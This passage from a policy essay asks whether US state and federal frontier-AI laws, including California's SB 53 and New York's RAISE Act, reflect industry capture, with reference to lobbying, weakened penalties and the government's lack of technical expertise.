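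Under the test that Wei and colleagues use, this design counts as capture only if it harms the public and industry influence caused it. Both are hard to establish. SB 53 probably helps the public compared with having no law, because it lets a state punish companies for breaking promises they could previously ignore. But it may do harm compared with a law that set minimum safety standards for everyone, so the judgment depends on whether legislators would otherwise have passed such a law or none at all.

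The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban.

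That sequence is consistent with capture but does not prove it. The changes also brought New York's law closer to California's, and a governor might want similar rules in both states so that companies can comply with both at once. To settle this, a researcher would need drafts, records of meetings and evidence of what Hochul would have signed without the lobbying. Even then, people who think the ban was unworkable would deny that dropping it harmed the public.

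Lobbying can also push towards stricter rules. OpenAI has asked for SB 53 to be extended and has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI may have asked for a duty to monitor models in training only after it was embarrassed into doing so itself, and the law may put the same burden on its rivals. But even a self-interested proposal isn't regulatory capture if it leads to a good law.

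Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly about regulation that was missing, weak, or favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence, 13 named advocacy and nine named the management of information. The accord fits the concern about agenda-setting. It came out of a meeting between the president and company leaders, and its four commitments concern how companies should check themselves. None of them creates an independent regulator with the power to stop a release. However, Trump had resisted new AI rules before the meeting, so he may already have agreed with the companies. The interviews record what experts believed in early 2024 and cannot show what caused a decision in 2026.

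The harder problem is that officials need information from companies. Developers know how their models behave in training, which safeguards fail and how long a test takes. Legislators who set technical thresholds without consulting them could easily choose ones that are useless or soon outdated. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological change had already made a congressional AI task force's proposals obsolete. Letting each company write its own framework reduces this risk, because a company can revise its tests faster than legislators can amend a law.

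This is a good argument for consulting companies, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. Industry gave evidence for the EU Code but did not have the final say on it. An airline's engineers may know more about an engine than any official does, but the public can still expect someone else to decide whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

Governments need their own experts to make such decisions. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding independent of the industry. New York has only begun building that expertise. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than four months before developers must start sending it incident reports.
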